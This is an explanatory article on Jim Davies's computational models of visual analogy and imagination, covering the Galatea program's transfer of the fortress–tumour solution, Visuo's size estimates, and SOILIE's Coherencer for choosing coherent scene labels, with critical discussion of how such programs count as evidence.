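# Jim Davies's Computational Models of Visual Analogy and Imagination

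## Who is Jim Davies, and what does it mean to model imagination on a computer?

Jim Davies is a cognitive scientist at Carleton University in Ottawa who builds computer programs as theories of how people think with images. He first studied philosophy at the State University of New York at Oswego. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, he took a master's in psychology and then, in 2004, a doctorate in computer science under the AI researcher Ashok Goel and the philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian. For his dissertation, *Constructive Adaptive Visual Analogy* (2004), he wrote Galatea, a program that solves a new problem by transferring the solution of an old one using only visual descriptions. He has been at Carleton since 2006 and set up the Science of Imagination Laboratory there. According to the publication list in Neurotree's *Jim Davies*, an entry in an online database of researchers,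 he published mostly on analogy and problem solving up to 2009 and mostly on imagination from 2011 on.

The Science of Imagination Laboratory's stated mission is to explain human visual imagination using the tools of AI. Its more concrete goal is a program that turns a small input into a detailed scene. A user might ask for a "cat on a sofa" and get back a flat image of a black cat on a white sofa in a living room. The program has to supply the colours and the room, which the user didn't mention, and the laboratory wants it to do so roughly as a person's mind would. The best known of these programs, SOILIE, takes a single query word and chooses what else belongs in the scene.

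### Where imagined pictures come from

In *The Science of Imagination*, the script of a talk at TEDxCarletonU, Davies (2010) separated two senses of "imagination". One is creativity, as when people praise a film director's imagination. The other is picturing something in the mind. Psychologists call this mental imagery, an experience that resembles perceiving something not present to the senses. The laboratory studies this second kind, which people use when they remember, plan, daydream or read a novel.

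Davies's theory is that three things constrain what a person imagines: their current surroundings, including the book in hand or the person asking; their knowledge of how the world works; and their visual memory, meaning everything they have ever seen. The laboratory works mainly on visual memory. Since nobody has a record of everything a person has seen, Davies used what he acknowledged was a proxy, about fifty thousand images from the web in which players of an online game, Peekaboom, had marked where each labelled object was. A program can learn from these images that skies usually appear above cars and roads below them. What people post on the web is a skewed sample of what they see, so any program that learns from it will be skewed too.

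The talk describes Visuo, a program by Davies's student Jonathan Gagné that turns the theory into a procedure for setting the size of an imagined thing. Suppose Visuo has been given many examples of crows, some labelled "large", and many of ravens, none labelled "large". It stores a distribution of sizes for crows, another for large crows, and a third for ravens. To imagine a large raven, it finds the concept closest in meaning to "raven", which here is "crow". It then works out what change turns the crow distribution into the large-crow distribution, and applies the same change to the raven distribution. If large crows were about a fifth longer than crows in general, Visuo would make large ravens roughly a fifth longer than ravens in general.

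Davies wanted programs that imagine things as the average person would. He answered the complaint that this is hardly creative by arguing that even the strangest invented worlds differ from the real one in only a few ways, so a program must know what is ordinary before it can depart from it. He described some ways to find out what the average person imagines. In his own laboratory, he asked people to imagine a triangle and then draw it, and they tended to put a flat side down. Two other researchers, Gosselin and Schyns, showed people about twenty thousand patterns of random dots and told them that some contained a letter S, though none did. When the researchers averaged the patterns in which a person had reported an S, a faint S appeared, in a slightly different typeface for each person.

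These clever tests use single shapes, which are much simpler than a scene such as a cat on a sofa. In 2025 Davies and three students published a study of 23 undergraduates that asked how many objects their imaginings contained and whether there was motion or colour. Carleton University's *Newly released paper by Prof. Jim Davies and 3 CU students* (2026) describes it as the first systematic look at the contents of people's imaginations. If so, the laboratory had been modelling average imaginings for about fifteen years before anyone systematically described them.

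### Programs as theories

A computational cognitive model is a working program that its maker offers as a theory of how people carry out a mental task. Davies and Francis, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*, call this kind of work Psychological AI. They distinguish it from Engineering AI, by far the larger part of the field, in which researchers build systems that behave intelligently without modelling any natural mind. A route planner that beats every human dispatcher would be a success as engineering but flawed as a cognitive model, because people do not plan that well and the model should make the same mistakes they do.

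In *A Computational Model of Visual Analogies in Design*, Davies, Goel and Nersessian give the usual reason for writing a psychological theory as a program. To write a program that runs, a researcher has to specify what it represents and how it reasons, which prose can leave vague.

Davies (2006) gives an example in his blog post *Hypothetical facts*. While teaching himself the programming language Python, he decided to write a function for *modus ponens*, the rule that "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P". He held that memory consists largely of short facts, each a relation between concepts, and that people take a stored fact as true by default. So he tried to store "if it's raining, you are wet" as a relation between two facts, "it's raining" and "you are wet". But his scheme treated every fact in memory as true, so the program could not store the conditional without also treating both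 of those facts as true. He was shocked that he had never run into this problem before.

Davies considered marking both facts "truth unknown," as a programmer with no interest in psychology would, but he found that messy. It also conflicted with his theory of memory. He believed that when people are short of attention, they first remember a false statement as true and add the correction only if they can spare the effort. Writing a few lines of code was enough to reveal that his theory ruled out the simple fix.

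### Analogy, and the format of mental images

Visuo's step from crows to ravens is a simple analogy, and Davies studied analogy before he studied imagination. Researchers divide analogy into stages, which an example from Davies and Goel's *Visuospatial Re-Representation in Analogical Reasoning* (2008) can illustrate. Someone who has only ever loaded film into a camera has to put batteries into a tape recorder. The camera problem, which the person has already solved, is called the source, and the tape recorder problem is called the target.

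- **Retrieval** finds the source in memory.
- **Mapping** pairs up the parts: film canister with battery, camera with recorder.
- **Transfer** carries the solution across, so that "open the back, slide the cylinder in" becomes a plan for the recorder.
- **Evaluation** checks whether the plan works.

The example is difficult for a program that classifies objects by function, because film stores pictures and batteries supply power, so the two descriptions don't match. In shape, however, the canister and the battery are both cylinders, and the camera and the recorder are both boxes that may have cylindrical holes. Davies and Goel hypothesize that people sometimes overcome such a mismatch by redescribing both problems visually. Galatea tests only the transfer stage and is given the first mapping. Evaluating a solution visually seems harder, because batteries can slide into place and still face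 the wrong way. Davies concluded in his dissertation that visual knowledge alone is not enough to judge the result of a transfer.

"Visual knowledge" can mean two things, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which one the mind uses. A depictive representation is like a picture and gives the value of each point in space, as a bitmap does. A symbolic representation describes something using discrete named elements and relations, such as "thick arrow, left of circle". Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are depictive, and compared them to a display on a cathode-ray tube that the "mind's eye" can scan. Supporters of this view could cite a 1973 experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people rotated letters and numbers. The further a character was from upright, up to 180 degrees, the longer people took to respond, as if they were turning a picture in their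 heads.

Zenon Pylyshyn held that the underlying format is a description. He argued that when people, especially children, reproduce something they have seen, their mistakes look like gaps in understanding rather than blurs in a picture. The timing results didn't persuade him either, because people know that turning an object further takes longer and may act out that knowledge when a psychologist asks them to imagine turning one. A symbolic format also explains how people can form endless new thoughts from a finite set of elements. The dispute faded without being resolved.

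Davies and Goel used symbolic descriptions in Galatea because symbols are discrete and abstract, and a program can order and combine them. These are programming reasons, which would hold whatever format the brain uses. Kosslyn could accept everything Galatea does and reply that people do the same job with pictures. The 2010 talk outlined a mixed approach to scenes, in which the program first chooses labels, sizes and positions, then fetches pixels to fill them. In 2020 Davies and S. N. Riley published a model of imagery made of simulated neurons, so not all of his models are symbolic.

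### Can a program that merely works count as evidence?

Davies and Francis wrote their paper to challenge a standard they often encountered among colleagues, that an AI program contributes to cognitive science only if its author compares it statistically with human data or an existing system. They make their case with a fable about Car World, where scholars measure every new vehicle by speed and traction. A student proposes a vehicle that will fly. Her committee asks whether it will be faster than the cars or grip better. When she says it will do neither, they can't see what she would be contributing.

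The fable reflects practical complaints. Dreaming, planning and reasoning yield few useful numbers. Modellers who rely on other people's experiments have only what those experimenters chose to record and publish, and modellers who run their own lose the time to build the model. Davies and Francis would therefore also accept work in which a program does something no program has done before, or uses a new method. They write that for such a program, working as designed "is an acceptable evaluation all by itself". In their view, the modeller should derive testable predictions but need not test them. Their precedent is Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, in which he made predictions and left the experiments to others.

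Engineering AI also has a place in their scheme. A working system shows that a method can do a task. Repeated failure is weak evidence that it cannot, and a theorem is much stronger evidence. For example, Minsky and Papert's mathematical work on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, showed that a learning system can learn only what it can represent. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues likewise describe a conception of AI as a source of formalisms, proofs and simulations for building theories of the mind.

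The obvious objection is that an existence proof shows only that a method is possible. The fable has the same weakness, because a plane that flies shows that its designer's aerodynamics were right but not how birds fly, which is the kind of question cognitive scientists are trying to answer. *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?* argues that methods completely unlike human cognition can reach human-level performance. Its example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which kept up a conversation by spotting keywords and turning the user's own phrases around. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said, more rudely, that AI is to psychology as Disneyland is to physics. Christopher Green, who examines that remark in *Fodor, functions, physics, and fantasyland*, traces the faith in AI methods to functionalism, the view that a mental state is nothing more than its role between inputs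 and outputs. He doubts that AI will tell psychologists much until they agree on what the basic things in their subject are.

Davies and Francis partly answer this by arguing that matching human data does not settle the matter either. A correlation establishes only what Pylyshyn called weak equivalence, meaning that the model and the person produce the same results. Separate experiments are needed to establish strong equivalence, meaning that they also use the same process. That is true, but a match with human data is still stronger evidence than a working program. A match with human timings or errors can rule out rival models that give the right answers at the wrong speed. A program that merely works rules out only the claim that the task could not be done, so its value depends on whether anyone had good reason to believe that claim. Davies and Francis themselves call a working model a step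 towards showing that human cognition works that way. Their argument also defends Davies's own programs, especially Galatea, which Davies has described as the first to transfer a problem-solving procedure using only visual information.

### Imagined beliefs

In Davies's work with the philosopher Jeanette Bicknell, an engineering idea became a theory about people. The theory concerns a kind of imagining that needs no picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes imagistic imagining from attitude imagining, in which a person treats a statement as fictional instead of believing it. Readers of *The Fellowship of the Ring* take in many statements about Middle-earth but almost never use them to draw conclusions about their own surroundings. What keeps these fictional statements separate from what readers believe about the real world?

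*A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* offers one answer, a "Possible World Box". This is a separate workspace in the mind that holds pretended statements in the same code as beliefs and runs the same inferences on them. Davies and Bicknell thought this separation was insufficient. They borrowed from CYC, a project begun in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. CYC sorts its statements into microtheories, which are internally consistent bundles that may contradict one another. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), which describes a later AI system that also uses microtheories, gives the example of a program that can store two incompatible models of physics and query them separately. Davies and Bicknell proposed that the mind tags each belief with the microtheories in which it is true.

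With tags, one belief can belong to many contexts. A single box would have to hold Middle-earth and next week's holiday plans together, and would need its own copy of every ordinary fact that holds in both, such as that people get hungry. The builders of such systems, though, used microtheories because they make a huge store of statements easier for human editors to maintain and reduce the work of deduction. Only the second reason could apply to a brain, which might well gain from shorter searches. Tags could also deal with the rain that troubled Davies in 2006, if "it's raining" held only in a hypothetical context. The mind would then need some way of knowing which context each new sentence belongs to as it arrives.

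## How does Davies's program solve problems by visual analogy?

Galatea copies an old problem's solution to a new problem step by step, using descriptions of what each problem looks like. Davies's main example is a pair of puzzles that the psychologists Gick and Holyoak used in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980).

In the first puzzle, a general wants to overthrow a dictator in a fortress. Many roads lead there, but they are mined, and a large group of soldiers would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. In the second, which Gick and Holyoak took from the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with a ray. A ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path and kill the patient. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different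 directions at the same time.

Most people need help to see the connection. In one of the study's experiments, 92% of participants solved the tumour problem with a hint and 20% solved it without one, according to Davies's online summary (2003).

### What Galatea starts with

Davies and Goel's 2008 paper lists three inputs to Galatea: the fortress problem with every step of its solution, the tumour problem without a solution, and a mapping between the two starting points, which pairs the army with the ray, for example. Galatea therefore never has to find the similarity between the problems, which most of the people without a hint failed to notice.

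Galatea describes each state of a problem as an s-image, or symbolic image, which is a list of statements rather than a picture. An example is that an element looks like an arrow, its thickness is "thin" and its location is "top". The vocabulary for these statements, Covlan (short for Cognitive Visual Language), has ten kinds of element: polygon, rectangle, triangle, ellipse, circle, arrow, line, point, curve and text. In the s-images for the two puzzles, the fortress and the tumour are both curves, and the army and the ray are both very thick arrows.

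Covlan also has 19 transformations, operations that turn one s-image into the next. Most move, rotate or resize an element, or add or remove one, much as drawing software does. A few set an element in motion within a single s-image, so Covlan can distinguish a spinning top from a chair that someone has turned to face the window. The fortress solution needs only two. *Decompose* replaces the thick arrow with several thinner ones, and *move-to-set* spreads them over the roads.

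### Splitting the ray

Galatea then runs through a loop of eight steps. On its first pass through the fortress and tumour problems, it does the following:

1. It takes the first s-image of each problem as the current pair.
2. It finds the transformation that leads to the next fortress s-image. This is *decompose*, with the number four attached.
3. It finds what the transformation acts on, which is the thick arrow for the army.
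4. It looks up the matching element in the tumour problem, which is the thick arrow for the ray.
5. It applies *decompose* to the ray and records the result, four thinner rays, in a new tumour s-image.
6. It links the original ray to the four new ones, and to the set that they form.
7. It links the new rays to the small armies in the second fortress s-image.
8. It checks whether the tumour problem now meets its goal. If not, it moves on to the next pair of s-images and starts again. If the fortress solution has no steps left, it gives up.

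Splitting the ray doesn't meet the goal, so Galatea starts a second pass. The next transformation in the fortress solution moves the set of armies to the set of roads. Galatea uses the links it made at the end of the first pass to match the new rays to the armies. It then moves the rays to the corresponding set of body areas, which solves the problem.

An earlier version moved each army to its road individually. Davies and Goel found this brittle, because it worked only if the number of roads matched the number of body areas. With sets, the two numbers can differ.

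Galatea made four rays because the fortress solution contained the number four, and it copies plain numbers unchanged. That causes no problem here, but it would in Davies and Goel's other everyday example, in which someone who has cut a sheet cake for four people has to divide a rectangular pizza among six. If the cake solution contained the step "decompose into four", Galatea would cut the pizza into only four pieces.

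Davies and Goel therefore stored a function instead of the number. The step in the cake solution is to cut as many pieces as there are members in the set of cake eaters. When Galatea transfers this step, it replaces the cake eaters with the pizza eaters, counts them, gets six and cuts six pieces. This works well, but the clever part was seeing that the cake was in four pieces because four people were eating it, and the person who described the cake problem had already done that.

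### Why redraw a problem?

The fortress and tumour problems also show in more detail how the visual redescription Davies and Goel proposed for the camera and tape recorder might work.

Suppose a program's memory describes an army as a group of soldiers, and a ray as a form of energy with a numerical intensity. The general's first step, "break up", separates a group into its members. A ray has no members, so the program can't apply the step to it. The program has put two things that are alike for this problem into different categories, which Davies and Goel call an ontological mismatch.

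In the visual redescription, which is called visuospatial re-representation, the army and the ray both become lines. "Break up" becomes *decompose*, which can split any line. The program solves the visual version, then translates the solution back. For the ray, *decompose* becomes "distribute", which divides one intensity among several weaker rays.

Redrawing could also help at earlier stages of analogy. Someone stuck on the tumour problem might picture the ray as an arrow, search memory for other arrows and recall the army. Davies and Goel expect redrawing to work best when appearance is relevant to the task. Galatea can transfer only steps that change how something looks, so it could transfer the step of enlarging a door but not of selling it.

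Galatea doesn't do the redrawing, however. It carries out only the visual half of the process, on s-images that people prepared in advance, knowing the solution they wanted. It would be natural to draw the army as a cluster of dots, but then it would no longer have the same shape as the ray, and the mismatch would return in visual form. A full theory needs to explain why someone who doesn't yet know the answer would draw an arrow.

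Davies and Goel also accept that a programmer could describe these two problems non-visually without any mismatch. They reply that mismatches are bound to arise in any large store of knowledge, since whoever describes rays won't be thinking about armies. That seems right, but a handful of problems encoded for the purpose cannot show that redrawing would resolve the mismatches in a large store.

### Is visual knowledge enough?

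In his dissertation, Davies made four claims, which he supported with the program, models of individual participants and a psychological experiment. The best known is that visual knowledge alone is enough to transfer some problem-solving procedures. One working example could establish this claim, because it covers only some procedures. By 2008 Galatea could handle three examples: the fortress and tumour, the cake and pizza, and a case of scientific reasoning by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

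Before Galatea started, people had already supplied the first mapping and chosen the shapes. In the pizza problem, they had also supplied the rule that the number of pieces should equal the number of eaters. The eaters are visible, but the idea that everyone should get a piece depends on knowing the purpose of the cutting. So the claim holds for the transfer itself, once people have decided which things correspond and which features matter.

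Davies and Goel "confidently conjecture" that visual knowledge is also enough for retrieval and mapping. They cite other programs that handle those stages, including work by Goel and his student Patrick Yaner. Yaner and Goel's *Visual Analogy* (2004) treats analogy as constraint satisfaction, a search for a set of pairings that breaks none of the given rules. Two other programs, VAMP.2 and DIVA, had found mappings for the tumour problem, but neither transferred the solution. Success at separate stages makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't show that one visual description can serve all of them, and Davies and Goel say that VAMP's approach is incompatible with theirs because VAMP uses bitmaps.

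Davies also claimed that visual knowledge is not enough to judge the result. Davies and Goel (2001), in *Visual Analogy in Problem Solving*, had already found that a program needs causal knowledge to tell whether a transferred solution is appropriate. In the tumour problem, an s-image of four thin rays around a curve does not show whether the rays together are strong enough to destroy the tumour, or whether each is weak enough to spare the tissue. Galatea's goal conditions are therefore non-visual.

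Davies also argued that a reasoner has to build intermediate states, and work out new mappings between them, to transfer a procedure whose steps must come in a strict order and which creates new objects along the way. When Galatea solves the tumour problem, the four thin rays don't exist at the start, so the first mapping can't include them, and without a new mapping the program couldn't identify what to move. This is a good argument about step-by-step transfer, visual or not. But people may be able to skip the intermediate states by taking the general idea of "many weak forces meeting in one place" from the fortress story and applying it directly to the tumour.

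*Proteus*, a 2008 paper named after the program it describes, treats this remapping as a separate stage of analogy, called "dynamic mapping generation", though Galatea already did it. The program's main addition is that it addresses all the major stages of analogy, while Galatea handles only transfer. The paper keeps the hypothesis that visual knowledge alone is sufficient for transfer, and uses the limits of visual knowledge to identify what non-visual knowledge is for.

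### Do people do it this way?

Davies's remaining claim, and the most psychological, is that visual knowledge helps people transfer a solution even when they also have non-visual knowledge they could use. Some of the support comes from models of individual people. In *A Cognitive Model of Visual Analogical Problem-Solving Transfer*, Davies, Goel and Nersessian (2005) used Galatea to model L14, a participant who had solved a complex problem by analogy. The problem involved both visual and non-visual knowledge, and the experimenters had encouraged L14 to use visual analogy. In another paper, they used models of two participants to support this claim and the claims about sufficiency and intermediate states. By 2009, in *A Computational Model of Visual Analogies in Design*, they had modelled four people working on design problems.

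Galatea has few working examples, so it is useful that these models show it can handle material its makers didn't invent. They are weaker evidence about how people think. Galatea simulated what the four designers saw and what they drew, but a mental process quite different from Galatea's could connect the two. With only four people, the study can't show how common the method is. L14 was also following a suggestion to use visual analogy, so that case is little evidence of what people do unprompted. The most important problem is that the claim that visual knowledge *helps* requires a comparison, and a model of one person's solution can't show how that person would have done without the visual knowledge.

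An experiment by David Craig, Richard Catrambone and Nersessian, which Davies (2003) summarised from an unpublished manuscript, did make such comparisons. In the first part, participants read a story before trying the tumour problem. One group read about someone killing a queen bee in her hive by pinching her between two sticks. Another read about two groups attacking a bunker without converging on it. The beehive group did better on the tumour problem both before and after a hint. In the second part, some participants sketched the story as they retold it, some used gestures, and a control group used words alone. The gesture group did better than the others before the hint. The sketchers did no better than the control group.

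The beehive result fits Davies's theory, since the sticks and the rays have the same spatial arrangement. The sketching result is harder to explain. If a shared shape brings the old problem to mind, drawing that shape should make people more likely to think of it, but it didn't. Davies could reply that people may form a mental image whether or not they draw, so sketching would add nothing. But that leaves the success of gesture unexplained. Gesture fits better with the theory of image schemas proposed by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. Image schemas are patterns drawn from bodily action and several senses, which people use to reason about the outside world. Davies and Goel see their own theory as similar but concentrate on what is visual and spatial, which may be too narrow given this evidence.

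### How other programs handle analogy

Other programs solved visual analogies before Galatea. ANALOGY, from the 1960s, answered intelligence-test questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" It worked out how to turn A into B, then looked for the answer that a similar change to C would produce. Letter Spirit took one stylised letter and designed the rest of the alphabet to match. Given an "f" without a crossbar, for example, it would design a "t" without one. Unlike Galatea, neither program transferred an ordered series of steps.

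The main rival theory is structure mapping. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people match two situations by their relations and largely ignore what the individual things are. For example, an electron is like a planet because each revolves around something. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on this theory, looks for the deepest and broadest set of relations that two descriptions share. It pairs each item with only one other, then carries over whatever one description has and the other lacks.

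Structure mapping removes part of the problem that Davies and Goel set out to solve. It can pair an army with a ray without a common category or shape if both travel towards a target and would do damage on the way. But the relations themselves still have to match. If one description uses "break up" and the other uses "distribute", the program has nothing to align. Redrawing might still help in that case.

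Lovett and Forbus (2017), in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, built this theory into a model of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each problem is a grid of images, usually three by three, with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the image that completes the pattern. The model creates its own symbolic descriptions from the images. It compares images using the Structure-Mapping Engine, records the differences, and applies them to another image to infer the missing one. That last step is close to what Galatea does when it applies the army's transformation to the ray.

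The model also describes each scene at three levels: groups of objects, single objects and the edges of objects. If two images don't align at one level, it redescribes them until they do. Lovett and Forbus criticised an earlier model of the same test because its makers had written the descriptions by hand. They pointed out that a program has little need to redescribe anything when people prepare descriptions that already line up. This criticism applies equally to Galatea.

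On the 60 problems of the standard version of the test, the model scored as well as the average American adult, and the problems that were hard for it were also hard for people. Lovett and Forbus then disabled some of the model's abilities and compared the resulting errors with human performance. They found that people have most trouble with problems that require more abstract descriptions or complicated redescription. This finding about people came from the sort of comparison with human data that Davies and Francis argued a modeller could do without. Galatea's results don't allow a similar analysis, because its three successes contain no pattern of errors.

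Other researchers have disagreed about whether a program should build its descriptions before comparing them. Douglas Hofstadter and his colleagues argued that describing and comparing are inseparable, and criticised the Structure-Mapping Engine for separating them. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended the separation. Galatea separates them completely, since people finish the descriptions before the program runs. Idiom, a later program by Grace, Gero and Saunders (2014), comes closer to what Davies and Goel wanted, because it learns new ways to interpret objects while trying to map between them.

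Goel later tried a format much closer to a picture. *A Fractal Approach Towards Visual Analogy* (McGreggor, Kunda and Goel, 2010) presents a preliminary model that uses only the greyscale values of pixels, so nobody has to decide in advance that something is an arrow. But it starts with images, as Lovett and Forbus's model does, whereas Davies's boldest idea was about a person who starts with a story about a doctor and a patient and has to think of drawing it.

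## How do his laboratory's programs decide what an imagined scene contains?

Galatea depended on people to describe what each problem looked like, but the laboratory's later programs work from stored examples. Visuo estimates how big or bright an imagined thing should be, and SOILIE chooses which things belong in the scene.

### Sizes from words

Given the phrase "small dog on a sunny street", Visuo produces numbers for the size of the dog and the brightness of the street. In *Visuo*, Gagné and Davies (2013) describe the memory behind these numbers. Visuo has a scale of 15 points, close together at the small end and far apart at the large end, and it records how near each new example lies to each point. A crow of size 10, in arbitrary "mental units", counts fully as a 10, two-thirds as a 5 and one-third as a 20. Visuo averages these scores over all the crows it has processed, so its record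 of crow size takes up no more space after a thousand crows than after one.

Visuo can estimate the size of a large raven from the sizes of large crows, which it selects as the closest match using WordNet, a database of word meanings. Because ravens are bigger than crows, a large crow might be only the size of a small raven. Visuo therefore matches the two size distributions by proportion rather than by absolute size, pairing the largest tenth of crows with the largest tenth of ravens, for example. It then takes a weighted average of the resulting distribution to get a single size.

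To decide how far apart to place two things linked by a preposition, Visuo uses the distance between the most similar pair in memory. It treats a bird over a forest as more like a bat over a tree than like clouds over a forest, even though the clouds example also includes a forest.

Gagné and Davies tested Visuo on images from Peekaboom, an online labelling game. A photograph doesn't show an object's real size, because a nearby cat can fill more of the frame than a distant tower, so they used the ratio of width to height. For each kind of object, they labelled the thinnest 30% of examples "thin", the next 40% "medium" and the rest "thick". They then withheld these labels for one kind and had Visuo estimate its thin, medium and thick ratios from another kind. The average error was 4.73% overall and below 1% for people. The worst estimate, for medium crows, was off by 16.57%. Visuo had based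 it on ravens, and the database contained only 12 of them.

The test was easier than it sounds because Visuo already had the unlabelled examples of the kind of thing it was estimating, and "thin" meant the thinnest 30% of every kind. It only had to find the thin end of a known distribution. People may well call some kinds of thing thin more readily than others, but Gagné and Davies left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

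### From one word to five labels

Visuo has to be told what a scene contains, such as a dog and a street. SOILIE starts from a single query word and fills in the rest using labels from two games. In the ESP Game, two players who couldn't communicate saw the same image and typed words for it. A word that both typed became a label. The game retired labels after repeated use, which pushed players beyond the most obvious words. In Peekaboom, one player then uncovered parts of the image until a partner could guess the label, which showed where the object was. The resulting database has about 10,000 different labels.

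Vertolli and Davies (2014), in *Coherence in the Visual Imagination*, explain how SOILIE uses them. Michael Vertolli was Davies's graduate student. For a query *q* and another label *l*, SOILIE calculates a co-occurrence probability, the share of images containing *q* that also contain *l*:

P(l|q) = |Iq ∩ Il| / |Iq|

Here Iq is the set of images labelled *q*, Il is the set labelled *l*, and the vertical bars mean the number of images in a set. If 100 images contain a mouse and 29 of those also contain a rat, P(rat|mouse) is 0.29.

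The order of the terms matters because the formula divides by the number of images containing the query. P(flowers|wedding) is high because most weddings have flowers, but P(wedding|flowers) is low because most flowers aren't at weddings.

Vertolli and Davies chose this measure for a psychological reason. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, also seems to help people construct imagined scenes, and some neuroscientists think its neurons record which parts of an experience occurred together. If so, a table of co-occurrence probabilities roughly approximates information the brain stores.

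Each SOILIE scene contains five labels, the query and four others. Vertolli and Davies based this on research suggesting that visual working memory holds about three to five objects of average complexity. They chose five partly because preliminary work had shown that larger sets made the differences between ways of choosing labels clearer. That reason is sensible for comparing programs but unrelated to how many things people imagine.

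Working memory researchers also count objects, while SOILIE counts labels. One image in the database has the labels "mouse", "rodent", "rat" and "animal", which probably all refer to the same creature. Labels like these appear together very often, so a program that looks for high co-occurrence will tend to choose several names for one thing.

Once SOILIE has its labels, it makes a collage from parts of images with those labels. In *Imagining Imagination*, a 2015 paper on their own computational framework for imagination, Heath, Dennis and Ventura called this "a rudimentary form of sensory imagination". By sensory imagination they meant recreating past experience, as opposed to combining ideas in new ways.

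### The trouble with "mouse"

SOILIE originally took the four labels with the highest co-occurrence probabilities, a method called top-n. For "mouse", the highest were:

| Label | Share of "mouse" images that also contain it |
|---|---|
| rat | 0.29 |
| ear | 0.19 |
| computer | 0.17 |
| animal | 0.13 |
| monitor | 0.12 |
| screen | 0.10 |

The top four therefore mistakenly combine a computer with a rat, an ear and an animal. Few photographs show both a rodent and a computer mouse, but SOILIE chooses from a list of probabilities derived from the images, not from the images themselves. The list for "mouse" doesn't record that the rats and the computers came from different pictures.

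In Nautilus' *The Neural Similarities Between Remembering and Imagining* (2019), Davies wrote that people easily avoid this problem by picking objects that go with one meaning of the word. That is very plausible for "mouse", though he cited no experiment on it. The example also shows that the laboratory considers a scene coherent when its contents belong to the same context, so a coherent scene could still have an impossible layout.

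Coherencer, the part of SOILIE that Vertolli wrote to fix the problem, also looks at how well the chosen labels go with each other. It works as follows:

1. It gathers every label that co-occurs with the query into a pool, and starts with the top four.
2. It looks up the co-occurrence probability for each ordered pair among the five labels, including the query. Five labels make 20 such pairs, because rat given computer and computer given rat count separately.
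3. It averages the 20 probabilities. If the average is above a threshold, it accepts the set.
4. If not, it discards the label with the lowest total co-occurrence with the others, and never considers that label again.
5. It swaps in another label from the pool and repeats the check. If the pool runs out, it produces no scene.

For "mouse", Coherencer would probably drop "computer". It appears with "mouse" fairly often but presumably seldom with "rat", "ear" or "animal", so its total should be low. Coherencer can do this without identifying the two meanings of "mouse".

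However, the average can exceed the threshold even when one label fits badly. Suppose four of the five labels go together well, with an average of 0.5 over the 12 probabilities among them, but the fifth almost never appears with the rest. The eight probabilities involving the fifth label are then close to zero, and the overall average is about 0.3. If the threshold is lower than that, Coherencer will keep the fifth label. Vertolli and Davies describe the threshold as a coarse version of a person's learned sense of what goes together, which could differ with experience or when someone is trying to be creative.

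Because the program can't reconsider labels, it can also miss one that fits badly with the first four but would fit perfectly with a later set. Researchers call this kind of method local hill search, because it improves one set step by step, like a walker who always heads uphill and may end up on a minor peak. Its speed is attractive because the database Vertolli and Davies used for their tests allows about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five labels.

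### Coherencer against Thagard's model

The philosopher Paul Thagard had proposed a general theory of coherence, in which some elements support each other, others conflict, and the most coherent set satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. He preferred to find that set with a connectionist model, a network of simple units that raise or lower one another's activity.

Vertolli and Davies built a version for SOILIE's task. Each label that co-occurs with the query gets a unit. Labels that have appeared together strengthen each other in proportion to their co-occurrence probability, and labels that have never appeared together weaken each other. The query's unit stays fully active. All units update at the same time, for up to 500 rounds, and the four most active labels join the query in the scene.

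To compare the two models, Vertolli and Davies removed every image with fewer than five labels, which left 23,115 images and 8,372 labels. They queried both models with each label 100 times and averaged the results. A model's scene counted as a success if at least one image in the database contained all five of the scene's labels. Coherencer succeeded on 5,238 queries and Thagard's model on 5,107.

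| | Coherencer succeeded | Coherencer failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Thagard's model succeeded** | 4,072 | 1,035 |
| **Thagard's model failed** | 1,166 | 2,099 |

That is 62.6% against 61.0%, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. The difference is small but statistically significant (*p* = .006), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vertolli and Davies also report φ = 0.44, which is the correlation between the two models' results in the table. It reflects how often the models succeed or fail on the same queries, which happened about 74% of the time. It would be the same if the two models swapped scores, so it doesn't measure the size of Coherencer's advantage.

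A bigger limitation is how Vertolli and Davies defined success. They wanted to know whether a model could recover the context that SOILIE loses when it reduces images to probabilities, and matching a stored image is a reasonable test of that. It is a weaker test of imagination, because a sensible scene fails if nobody uploaded a picture of it. "Mouse, rat, rodent, animal, ear" passes because one image has all five labels, although a person might see only a rodent with an ear. The comparison included no scenes that people had imagined.

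Vertolli and Davies suggested that for simple associations the mind may work like Coherencer, changing one thing at a time and settling for a good enough result. They didn't claim to have refuted Thagard, whose own examples mostly concern higher-level reasoning. Davies later added that people are unaware of the candidates their minds reject, which would explain why an imagined birthday party seems to appear all at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test because people can't report the changes.

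In a longer paper, *Coherence in the Visual Imagination*, Vertolli, Kelly and Davies (2018) again found that Coherencer produced more coherent scene descriptions than both top-n and the connectionist model. They also compared storing associations as co-occurrence probabilities with storing them as holographic vectors, long lists of numbers in which many associations are superimposed. Co-occurrence probabilities worked better, and a better method of choosing labels improved the results with either. These results are evidence that Coherencer's success doesn't depend on one way of storing memories. They had tentatively reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *Compression and decompression in cognition* (2014).

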